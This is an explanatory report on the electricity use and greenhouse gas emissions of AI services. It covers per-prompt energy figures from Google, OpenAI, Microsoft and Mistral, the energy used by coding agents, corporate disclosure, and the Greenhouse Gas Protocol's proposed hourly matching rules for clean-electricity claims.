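# Governing the Energy Use and Emissions of AI Services

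## How an AI service uses electricity and who controls it

An AI service is a trained model that people use over the internet, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or image generator. The model runs in a data centre, a building that holds thousands of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises governments, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, April 2026). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide that year (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*). Much of the electricity data centres use still goes to ordinary computing such as email, video and company databases.

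Governments take an interest in AI's electricity use because it is growing quickly. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that specialise in AI used 50% more, while world electricity demand rose 3%. Some of the electricity used for AI goes into training new models. The rest goes into inference, which means running a trained model when a user makes a request.

### From the screen to the power station

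When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, their laptop and the network use a little electricity, which published figures for AI usually leave out. The provider (the company that develops the model or offers it as a service) runs software that splits the contract into tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a word. The model reads these tokens together and then writes its summary one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, so a long answer uses more energy than a short one.

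The energy a request uses is roughly the number of tokens times the energy per token. The user affects the number of tokens by asking for a paragraph or for ten pages, but the provider affects it far more. The provider chooses the default model, the usual length of an answer, and whether the model writes out long intermediate reasoning before replying. It also decides whether to offer agents, which carry out a task in many steps and call the model again at each one. The IEA estimates that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation. In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has also fallen at least tenfold annually. Any figure for the energy of a request therefore goes out of date quickly and applies only to the kind of request measured.

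The computing happens on accelerators, chips built for the large matrix multiplications that make up a neural network. Newer chips do more multiplications per unit of energy, and smaller models need fewer of them. The provider's software also affects energy use, because it helps determine how many users an accelerator serves at once. As an illustration, a chip that draws 1,000 watts and produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users uses 1 joule per token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 joules, or about 0.14 watt-hours (Wh). If the chip serves too few users at once and produces only 100 tokens a second at the same power, the same answer takes about 1.4 Wh.

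Ordinary processors, memory and network equipment in the same server as the chip might add 0.06 Wh to the well-run case, for a total of 0.20 Wh. Because demand varies over the day and machines fail, the provider also keeps extra accelerators switched on with the model loaded, and these draw power even when idle. The provider decides how many to keep on by weighing cost against how long users wait, and some providers fill the quiet hours with work that can be done at any time. The request's fair share of this idle electricity use might add another 0.05 Wh, for a total of 0.25 Wh.

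Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator, the company that runs the data centre, has to remove. The IEA expects that by 2027 one advanced rack, a cabinet of servers the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Fans, pumps and chillers use electricity, and more is lost in transformers and backup batteries. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, the 0.25 Wh request becomes 0.30 Wh at the building's meter. PUE covers only the building, so a hall of idle servers can score as well as a busy one, which is a problem for the EU's data-centre label.

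The operator's choice of site determines the mix of power stations that supplies the building. The utility or grid company decides the size, timing and terms of the site's grid connection, usually under a regulator's supervision. In the United States, where connections are slow, some developers are planning gas-fired generators on their own sites instead of waiting. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) of such generators may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. These sites have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand to cope with breakdowns and the sharp swings in an AI data centre's load.

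A rule could in principle address any of these parties, but they differ in what they can do about electricity use. Users are numerous and cannot see how much electricity their requests use. Providers control the model, the defaults and the spare capacity, which together account for most of the variation between requests. Operators control the building, its location and its power contracts, and utilities control connections and tariffs. Some large companies, including Google, are both provider and operator. A smaller provider usually rents its computing, so it has the token counts while the operator has the electricity bill, and neither can work out the energy a request uses without the other's numbers.

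### From watt-hours to emissions

A watt-hour is the energy that a device drawing one watt uses in an hour. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 watt-hours. Emissions are the electricity used multiplied by its carbon intensity, the grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per kWh. CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. A grid that runs mostly on hydro, nuclear or wind power might have a carbon intensity of around 50 grams per kWh, and one that runs mostly on coal around 700.

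The request above used 0.30 Wh, or 0.0003 kWh. On the clean grid, that emits 0.0003 × 50 = 0.015 grams of CO2. On the coal-heavy grid, it emits 0.0003 × 700 = 0.21 grams, fourteen times as much for the same computation. Even a billion such requests a day would use only about 0.11 TWh a year, a few hundredths of one percent of what data centres consume. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Short text answers therefore cannot explain the growth in demand. But a task that takes a thousand times more energy emits 15 grams on the clean grid and 210 grams on the coal-heavy one, and a busy agent may run many such tasks in a day.

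None of this includes embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and buildings. Analysts spread these emissions over all the work the equipment does in its lifetime, so the amount assigned to one request depends on guesses about how long the equipment will last and how much work it will do. Embodied emissions make up the largest share of the total where the electricity is clean, because generating that electricity emits less.

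Companies sort their emissions into three scopes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate carbon accounts. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from a data centre's diesel backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity a company buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including the factories that make its chips. Because the scopes follow ownership, emissions from the same kilowatt-hour can fall under different scopes for different organisations. They are Scope 2 for an operator that buys the electricity, and Scope 3 for both a provider that rents the servers and a university that subscribes to the provider's chatbot. If the operator burns gas in its own turbines, the emissions are its Scope 1.

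Scope 2 emissions can be counted in two ways, which can give very different results. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounting uses the buyer's contracts and certificates. An energy certificate (in the EU, a guarantee of origin) is a tradable record that one megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kWh, was generated from a given source. A data centre that uses 100 million kWh a year on the coal-heavy grid has location-based emissions of 70,000 tonnes. If the company buys 100,000 certificates from wind farms elsewhere, its market-based emissions can be zero, although the same power stations supply the building. The certificates need only come from roughly the same year and the same broad market. Hourly matching would remove this looseness by counting clean electricity only in the hour it is generated.

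### Projections to 2030

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand, and that use at AI-focused sites would triple. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even ones not yet in force, but does not assume that they will keep every pledge, as Evans (2026) explains in *IEA* for the climate news site Carbon Brief. AI accounts for three quarters of the increase, according to InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage. That would be roughly 390 TWh a year of extra demand.

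Going from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years requires growth of about 15.5% a year, slightly less than the 17% of 2025, so the projection does not assume that growth will speed up. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology keep the projection from being higher. The agency thinks electricity use could be higher after 2030 if manufacturers clear those bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses spread. It acknowledges that the outcome depends on efficiency, the number of users and what the models can do, all of which are changing fast, and it asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

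The numbers look smaller when compared with the whole power system. Data centres will account for around a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. But global averages offer little reassurance to a region where developers want to connect several large sites at once.

### Less energy, lower emissions, less strain

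Public debate about AI's footprint tends to treat three aims as one: using less electricity, emitting less greenhouse gas, and putting less strain on the grid and on other customers' bills. A measure that serves one aim can do nothing for the others or make them worse.

Better chips, smaller models, shorter answers and lower overhead reduce the electricity used per task, but total use can still rise. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes efficiency improving at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet projects that data centres' electricity consumption will double because more people are using AI and using it for heavier work. Some of that growth may be a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency itself increases use, but how much is hard to say.

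Emissions depend on where and when the electricity is generated. Moving a workload from the coal-heavy grid to the clean one in the example above cuts its emissions by 93% without reducing its electricity use. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres in 2030 and coal to supply nearly half of it for AI data centres in China, while renewables meet about 70% of data centres' needs in the EU. Worldwide, data centre emissions are projected to rise by 70% as electricity use doubles, which implies that the average kilowatt-hour gets cleaner by roughly 15%, far too little to offset the growth. Gas plants are already on order in the US, where investment in gas power tripled in 2025. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) attributes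 the increase to both data centres and soaring turbine prices, so part of it reflects more expensive equipment rather than extra capacity.

The strain a data centre puts on the grid depends on its location and its power, the rate at which it draws electricity at a given moment. If a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts shuts down for the 50 hours of the year when the grid is shortest of supply, it uses only 0.6% less electricity over the year, and its emissions barely change. Yet the grid company may be able to avoid building a power line or a plant for those hours. Cutting a customer's use in this way is called curtailment. An operator that installs its own gas turbines also relieves the grid and its neighbours, but it probably emits more.

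Requests for grid connections are hard for planners to interpret. Britain's 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build all of them, and those they do build often request a larger connection than they need at first because they add servers over several years. If a utility builds for the full request and the load never comes, somebody else pays for the idle equipment. But where a system has electricity to spare, a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales, according to the IEA.

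Governments, standard-setters and companies have four broad kinds of tool for these aims. Disclosure gives figures to the public or a regulator, as with Google's published energy figure for a single AI prompt, the energy clause of the EU AI Act and the EU's database of data centres. Accounting rules set how emissions are counted. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its treatment of clean-electricity claims, and a university's attempt to count the emissions of the AI it buys shows what a customer can do with the available figures. Standards grade or constrain a product, as with the EU's A-to-G label and planned minimum requirements for data centres, or a German proposal that providers make an efficient model the default. Prices and conditions apply to data centres' grid connections, and Ireland, Texas and Ohio have each tried a version of these.

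## Google's energy figure for a single AI prompt

In August 2025 Google became the first large AI provider to publish a measurement of the electricity its own service uses per request. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Outsiders had previously estimated energy use from chip specifications and guesses about the length of a typical answer. A widely cited 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT request at about 3 Wh, and later estimates ranged from 0.3 Wh to almost 7 Wh. Google, Microsoft and Meta had declined to share a figure, according to Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency*.

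### What Google counted

For a day or longer, Google's engineers metered the servers that run Gemini, including those for the supporting models that classify and route prompts. They added the building's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts in the same period. Accelerators account for 0.14 Wh of the result (58%), processors and memory in the same servers for 0.06 Wh (25%), idle spare machines for 0.02 Wh (10%), and the building's overhead for 0.02 Wh (8%). Google left out the network, the user's own device, data storage and the training of the model.

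Many outside benchmarks measure little more than the chips' energy use. To see the effect, Elsworth and colleagues recalculated Google's figure using only the accelerators, in the tenth of its data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh. Leaving out the other components removes 0.10 Wh, and choosing the most efficient sites removes another 0.04 Wh. A company could therefore report a flatteringly low figure without falsifying anything. Benchmarks can also overstate energy use. Some send the chips one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but wastes most of a chip's capacity. Two benchmarks of the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold because of choices like these.

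Google's median is unusual because it is based on each model's average energy per prompt, not on the energy used by individual prompts. Its engineers calculated that average for each model behind the app, ranked the models by it, and published the average for the model that answers the 50th-percentile prompt. Google's reason for using a median is that a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would pull up the mean. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical user's request. But suppose six in ten prompts go to a small model that uses 0.24 Wh and the other four go to a model that uses ten times as much. The published figure would be 0.24 Wh, even if the larger model's energy use doubled.

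Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper also lacks a precise definition of a prompt. It does not give the number of tokens in the median prompt either, so readers cannot scale the figure to requests of other lengths.

### The 33-fold and 44-fold falls

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt's energy fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it started at about 8 Wh. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. "Better models" covers more efficient architectures, lower-precision arithmetic and distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one. The figure depends on which model answers the median prompt, so moving most users from a large model to a small one lowers it in a single step. This does save energy per prompt, but some of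 the 33-fold fall may have come from such a switch and be hard to repeat.

Emissions per prompt fell 44-fold over the same year, to 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. Most of the difference between this and the 33-fold fall in energy use comes from how Google counts emissions. The paper uses market-based accounting, which includes the effect of Google's clean-energy contracts. By that method, the carbon intensity of its electricity fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh. By the location-based method, it fell from 366 to 345 grams. Using the location-based figures and keeping the paper's estimate for making the hardware, emissions per prompt fell about 35-fold, to about 0.09 grams, three times the published amount.

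Most of the improvement therefore remains under a different accounting method, but the emissions figure itself changes substantially. The choice of method matters even more for the company as a whole. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports 2025 Scope 2 emissions of 15.1 million tonnes under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based method. The dispute over revising the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is largely about how much of that difference a company should be allowed to claim.

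### Other companies' figures

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 essay that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) modelled a well-run service with a leading model. Their median estimate is 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They calculate that well-known public estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

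In July 2025 the French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle analysis of its Mistral Large 2 model, which also covers the manufacture of the hardware. The consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME worked on it, and two other consultancies reviewed it, as Willison notes. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* puts emissions from training the model and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams, so the total equals the emissions of about 18 billion such replies.

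| Source | Figure | What it describes | How the company got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Google | 0.24 Wh | Average for the model that answers the median Gemini text prompt | Measurement of its own servers |
| Altman, OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | An "average" ChatGPT query, contents unknown | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, Microsoft | 0.31 Wh | Median query to a large, efficient service | Model with assumed conditions |
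| Mistral AI | 1.14 g CO2e | One 400-token reply | Life-cycle analysis |

Mistral's emissions figure for one reply is 38 times Google's figure for one prompt, but the two companies measured different things. Google's clean-energy contracts lower its figure, and Mistral fixed the length of the reply while Google did not. Mistral also did not publish the electricity used. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the reply would have used 23 Wh on a clean grid emitting 50 grams per kWh, or 1.6 Wh on a coal-heavy grid emitting 700 grams per kWh.

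The three watt-hour figures look surprisingly close, given that one is a measurement, one a modelled estimate and one a remark. Outside estimates are similar. Bahi (2026) finds in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates, that five independent figures for ordinary chat services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh once they cover the same parts of the system. This is decent evidence that a short text answer from a large, well-run service used a few tenths of a watt-hour in 2025.

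### What the figure tells a regulator

If Gemini received a billion text prompts a day, at 0.24 Wh each, they would use about 88 GWh a year. OpenAI reported that volume for ChatGPT in December 2024. The total would be less than 0.02% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. Google used 43.6 TWh that year, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, about 500 times as much as the prompts would use. The true total for the prompts would be higher, because multiplying a median by a count leaves out the extra energy of the heaviest requests, but even ten times as much would be only 2% of Google's electricity use.

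The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes that Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. The environmental report that disclosed the rise also repeated the figure of a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. The increase in demand was roughly 12 TWh, more than 130 times what a billion prompts a day would use in a year. A regulator could not have learned of this increase from the per-prompt figure alone.

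Google's paper compares the energy used by the median prompt to less than nine seconds of television. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this "classic PR" because the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day. The larger problem, which that criticism misses, is that the paper gives no figure for the other work Google's data centres do, such as training, video, AI features in other products, cloud services for customers and ordinary computing, which accounts for almost all of their energy demand.

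Google could disclose much more from the data it already has. To calculate the energy per prompt, its engineers had to add up the energy used by every model behind the app and count the prompts each one answered. Those totals would show how much electricity the service uses and how fast it is growing, but Google published only the energy per prompt.

The paper has been more useful as a template for measurement. It defines which components to count and shows how much each adds to the total, and other researchers have adopted its ratios. When a study measured only the chips' energy use, for example, Bahi multiplies the result by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its chip-only figure.

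### Reasoning, video and agents

Bahi's database holds 134 estimates from 13 sources and is mainly useful for tasks that Google's figure does not cover. He adjusts each estimate to include the chips, the rest of the server and the building's overhead, but leaves out idle machines because only Google's estimate counts them fully. He then takes the median of the estimates he judges comparable.

| Task | Central estimate | Range | Evidence |
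|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | Seven estimates, including Google's measurement |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | Ten modelled estimates, nine from one study |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | Three measurements of open models |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | One user's logs |

The table's figures become less reliable as energy use rises. Changing the adjustment factors moves the central values by at most 12%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the underlying studies or from having only one study. For video, the highest figure is 220 times the lowest, and both describe open models rather than the commercial services that most people use. No provider has published measurements of its own leading video or agent systems.

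The agent figure comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026) by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. He studied eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps a log on the user's computer of the exact number of tokens in each model call. In that time he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 model calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens. That is about 2.9 million tokens per prompt, compared with around a thousand for an ordinary chat exchange.

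The text that Hausfather received made up only about 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were "cache reads", because an agent rereads its whole working memory each time it runs a command or opens a file. The provider stores the results of earlier processing, so rereading a token uses much less energy than processing it the first time, but only the provider knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it uses 10% as much, because Anthropic charges about 10% of the normal price for cache reads, and tested 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits.

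Hausfather used three published sets of factors to convert tokens to energy. One comes from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), which worked backwards from an estimate for a chat query to the energy per token. Couch's factors are 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million read for the first time and 39 Wh per million re-read. Applied to Hausfather's rounded shares, they give about 25 kWh for writing, 45 kWh for fresh reading and 120 kWh for re-reading, or 190 kWh in all. If re-reading a token used only 1% as much energy as reading it for the first time, the total would drop to about 80 kWh. Hausfather's own best estimate is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh, which gives the 150 Wh per prompt in the table. At the published rates for chat, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

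Hausfather counted his tokens exactly but had to estimate their energy use, whereas Google measured energy use without publishing token counts. He is also a heavy user by his own account. Couch's median session with the same tool used about 41 Wh, compared with roughly 600 Wh for Hausfather's. The exact multiple of Google's median is therefore uncertain, but even the low end of Hausfather's range, 60 Wh per prompt, is 250 times as high.

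At that size, a modest amount of agent use takes more energy than all of a person's chatting. Bahi's example of a day's use includes twenty short answers, three reasoning answers and one agent task, and the agent task takes 85% of the energy. If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day and asked for twenty short answers, this use would draw about 63 GW on average, close to the 64.5 GW projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast. Efficiency gains would lower the figure, while counting idle machines and training, which it leaves out, would raise it.

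### Disclosure in 2026

Google has not published a newer figure. It still cites the comparison of May 2024 with May 2025 on its sustainability site, where it calls the comparison a "point-in-time analysis" that is subject to change and says nobody has independently verified the estimates. Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, according to Hausfather. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, though both were preparing to go public. Microsoft discloses more about its buildings than about its models. Its 2026 report gives power and water metrics for individual data centre locations, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), while Amazon does not disclose how much electricity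 it uses.

Outside researchers are filling the gap with better estimates. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm, released the *CLEER Dashboard* to compare closed models, which outsiders can use but not run on their own hardware. The dashboard starts with open models measured on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and infers its energy use from theirs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's large models used nearly four times as much energy on average as their smaller ones, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will prove it with data.

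Emissions estimates still depend heavily on assumptions. The dashboard's defaults are a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas generators at 640 grams per kWh, while Google reports a PUE of 1.09 and, after accounting for its electricity contracts, 94 grams. The same computation therefore emits about nine times as much under the dashboard's defaults as under Google's figures. Even a reader who accepts one set of numbers may not know which model to apply it to, because since GPT-5, ChatGPT has chosen the model behind each answer according to the difficulty of the question (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT*).

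On 23 June 2026, at London Climate Action Week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He called on every major AI company to "measure and publicly disclose" its carbon, water and land footprints, according to the transcript in the UN's *London / Guterres Climate and Energy* (2026), and he repeated the call in July. He also asked the companies to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. The initiative aims to make impacts comparable across companies, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Some supporters want disclosure to be mandatory, but Guterres can only request it, and his list does not include electricity use or the energy used by individual tasks.

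Companies and people who work with them give several reasons for not disclosing more. Gamazaychikov told Axios that competition and being listed on the stock market make firms reluctant to share. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, supports disclosure by everyone who builds data centres but wants a single standard. Google's own researchers suggest that the lack of an agreed method helps explain why providers have published so little. Few investors or regulators insist on disclosure, either. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked Raimonde and Maxwell what incentive a company has to discuss a risk that it need not report and that shareholders do not ask about.

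The competitive worry is partly justified, since a rival could use energy per token to help estimate what a model costs to run. It is a weaker reason to withhold a service's annual total, which would reveal little about any one model. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have also suggested ways to protect trade secrets, such as sharing anonymised data, according to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint*. Google published its figure without revealing the size of its models. The lack of a standard makes figures hard to compare, but Google and Mistral still chose a method and explained it.

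From November 2026, California's SB 253 will require companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it is measuring its footprint with the carbon-accounting firm Watershed, and OpenAI is coordinating with its data centre partners. But both companies rent much of their computing, so they may be able to classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3, which California does not plan to make companies report until 2027. The law also requires companies to report only their total emissions, so even a complete report would not show how much energy a chatbot or a coding agent uses.

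## The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision of clean-electricity claims

California's SB 253 requires companies to count their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which also defines the location-based and market-based totals in Google's reports. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members are companies, founded the Protocol in 1997, according to the news site Decarbonfuse. Its standards are voluntary, but other bodies have made them close to compulsory. The EU's sustainability reporting standards refer to them, as do those of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes rules for what companies tell investors. In Canada, a company accused of greenwashing could defend a climate claim by showing that it used an internationally recognised method such as the Protocol,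 although proposed amendments would drop that test, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. A change to the Protocol can therefore alter what companies report even where no legislature has voted on the change.

A working group of around 45 specialists drafts changes to the Scope 2 rules, and an Independent Standards Board decides whether to approve them. Some of the specialists have a commercial interest in the outcome. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting Minutes* (2025) lists attendees from Microsoft, the wind developer Ørsted, the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, and EnergyTag, a non-profit that promotes hourly certificates, as well as from environmental groups such as NRDC. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets criteria for companies' climate targets, and the foundation behind the ISSB both send observers to the board's meetings.

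### One data centre, two totals

The current Scope 2 rule, which dates from 2015, requires every company to report a location-based total and, where contractual information exists, a market-based total. Certificates must match the company's electricity use "as close as possible" in time, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). In practice, companies match them over a year.

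A data centre that uses 100 GWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 100,000 certificates from solar farms, its market-based total falls to zero.

The data centre draws a steady 11.4 megawatts. The solar farms generate the same 100 GWh over the year, but they produce far more than the data centre can use at midday and nothing after dark. If the data centre can use only 40 GWh of their output as it is generated, other power stations supply the remaining 60 GWh. At the grid's average intensity, those stations emit 24,000 tonnes, which the market-based total does not include.

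Annual matching can also be very cheap. At an illustrative $3 per certificate, the operator would pay $300,000 to remove 40,000 tonnes from its market-based total, or $7.50 a tonne. Its electricity bill would be $7 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. If the solar farms have been running for ten years and cover their costs from electricity sales, the $300,000 does little more than change who may claim their output. If the operator had instead signed a long contract that let a developer borrow the money for a new farm, it would have caused some clean generation, but its market-based total would still be zero.

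### The gap in the large companies' reports

Alphabet's contracts and certificates reduced its market-based emissions for 2025 to 2.8 million tonnes, 81% below its location-based total. Older reports from its competitors show wider gaps. Microsoft reported about 10 million tonnes by the location-based method for its 2024 financial year and about 0.26 million by the market-based method. Meta reported nearly 4 million tonnes by the location-based method for 2022 and 273 tonnes by the market-based method.

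These differences reflect purchasing more than efficiency. The market-based totals alone suggest that Meta had practically no emissions from electricity and that Google had a serious problem, although both were running very large data centres on ordinary grids. The location-based totals better reflect how much fossil generation the companies' demand draws on, but they give a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm.

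Amazon matched its entire global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose, according to *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026). This can happen because matching lowers only the market-based Scope 2 total, and Amazon has substantial other emissions, including those from building data centres and running delivery vans.

The market-based method also lowers reported emissions more in some regions than in others. An International Telecommunication Union study, covered in Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*, found that technology firms in North America sourced 68% of their electricity from renewables, compared with 18.5% for firms in East Asia and the Pacific, which used the most electricity. Part of that difference may come from how easily firms can buy clean-power contracts in each region.

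### Same hour, same grid

In July 2025 the Independent Standards Board approved proposed changes for public consultation. GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) keeps the two totals but tightens the market-based one. Large users would have to match each certificate to electricity they used in the same hour. The power would also have to come from a plant that could plausibly deliver to the user. In Europe the plant and user would have to be in the same electricity price zone, and in most other countries they would have to be in the same country or connected grid, whichever is smaller. For the United States the Protocol asked respondents to choose among three maps of grid regions.

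A company could still claim power from a neighbouring region if, in the hour of the claim, the electricity price where it uses the power were less than 1.05 times the price where the plant generates it. A larger difference usually means that the lines between the regions are full.

Two less publicised changes could matter as much. The proposal would let a company claim no more than its proportional share of "standard supply", meaning power from plants that all customers pay for, such as publicly owned dams or plants built under a government mandate. Today a large buyer can sometimes acquire the certificates from such plants and leave other customers with a dirtier mix. For electricity that no certificate covers, companies can now use the grid's average emissions rate if no figure exists for the region's unclaimed electricity. The proposal would require them to use the average rate for fossil-fuel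 plants instead.

That last change has a striking effect on the example. Suppose that the fossil plants on the 400-gram grid average 700 grams per kWh.

| Method | Use covered by certificates | Intensity applied to the rest | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Not counted | 400 g/kWh | 40,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, annual matching | 100 GWh | None left | 0 |
| Hourly matching, rest at the grid average | 40 GWh | 400 g/kWh | 24,000 tonnes |
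| Hourly matching, rest at the fossil average | 40 GWh | 700 g/kWh | 42,000 tonnes |

A company that bought solar certificates to cover its whole year's electricity use could thus go from reporting zero to reporting more than its location-based total. Its share of standard supply would lower the figure, for example to 33,600 tonnes if that share covered a fifth of the 60 GWh. Sustainability managers understandably did not welcome the proposal, but its rationale is that other customers have already claimed much of the grid's clean power, so using the grid average would count that power twice.

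Smaller users would be exempt from hourly matching, though not from the rule on location. The Protocol asked whether the threshold should be 5, 10 or 50 GWh a year in each market region, and whether to add a test of company size or use one instead. A steady load of 5.7 megawatts uses 50 GWh a year, so any large AI data centre would exceed even the highest threshold. But because the threshold applies to each region separately, a company that used 40 GWh in each of ten regions could consume 400 GWh a year without matching any of it hourly if the threshold were 50 GWh. According to the Protocol's initial analysis, most companies that report to the disclosure organisation CDP would be exempt, but the vast majority of the electricity would still be covered.

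Companies without hourly meters could estimate their use from a standard profile or divide the year's total evenly across its 8,760 hours. The estimate would be fairly accurate for a data centre, which uses electricity at a nearly constant rate. The Protocol is also considering a legacy clause that would let existing long-term contracts keep counting under the old rules. The large technology companies hold many such contracts, so a generous clause could delay most of the effect on their reported totals for a decade or more.

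### Whether hourly matching adds clean power

The simplest argument for hourly matching is accuracy, since a data centre cannot run at midnight on solar power generated at noon unless that power is stored. The more important argument is that it would steer investment towards supplying clean power when it is scarce. When buyers can use certificates from any hour, they choose the cheapest, which come from times and places that already have plenty of wind or sun. If a certificate for a windless winter evening were worth more, the extra money would go to whoever could supply clean power then, such as the owner of a battery or a geothermal plant.

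Researchers who model power systems mostly support this argument. They add a block of company demand to a grid model, impose an accounting rule on the buyers and simulate which plants get built. Under annual matching, the buyers mostly contract with wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway, and total emissions hardly change. Emissions fall more when the supply has to be new, nearby and matched by the hour.

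Modelling of the European grid at the Technical University of Berlin found that a buyer can match 90% to 95% of its electricity use hour by hour for a fairly small premium over annual matching, but that the last few per cent are much more expensive with existing technology. The sun is up for about half the hours in a year, so a data centre with a flat load can match at most about 50% of its use with solar power alone, however many solar farms it buys from. Adding wind and some batteries would raise that share considerably. The last few per cent are probably so expensive because covering the occasional dark, still week would take either a great many batteries that sit idle for most of the year or a plant that can run at any time.

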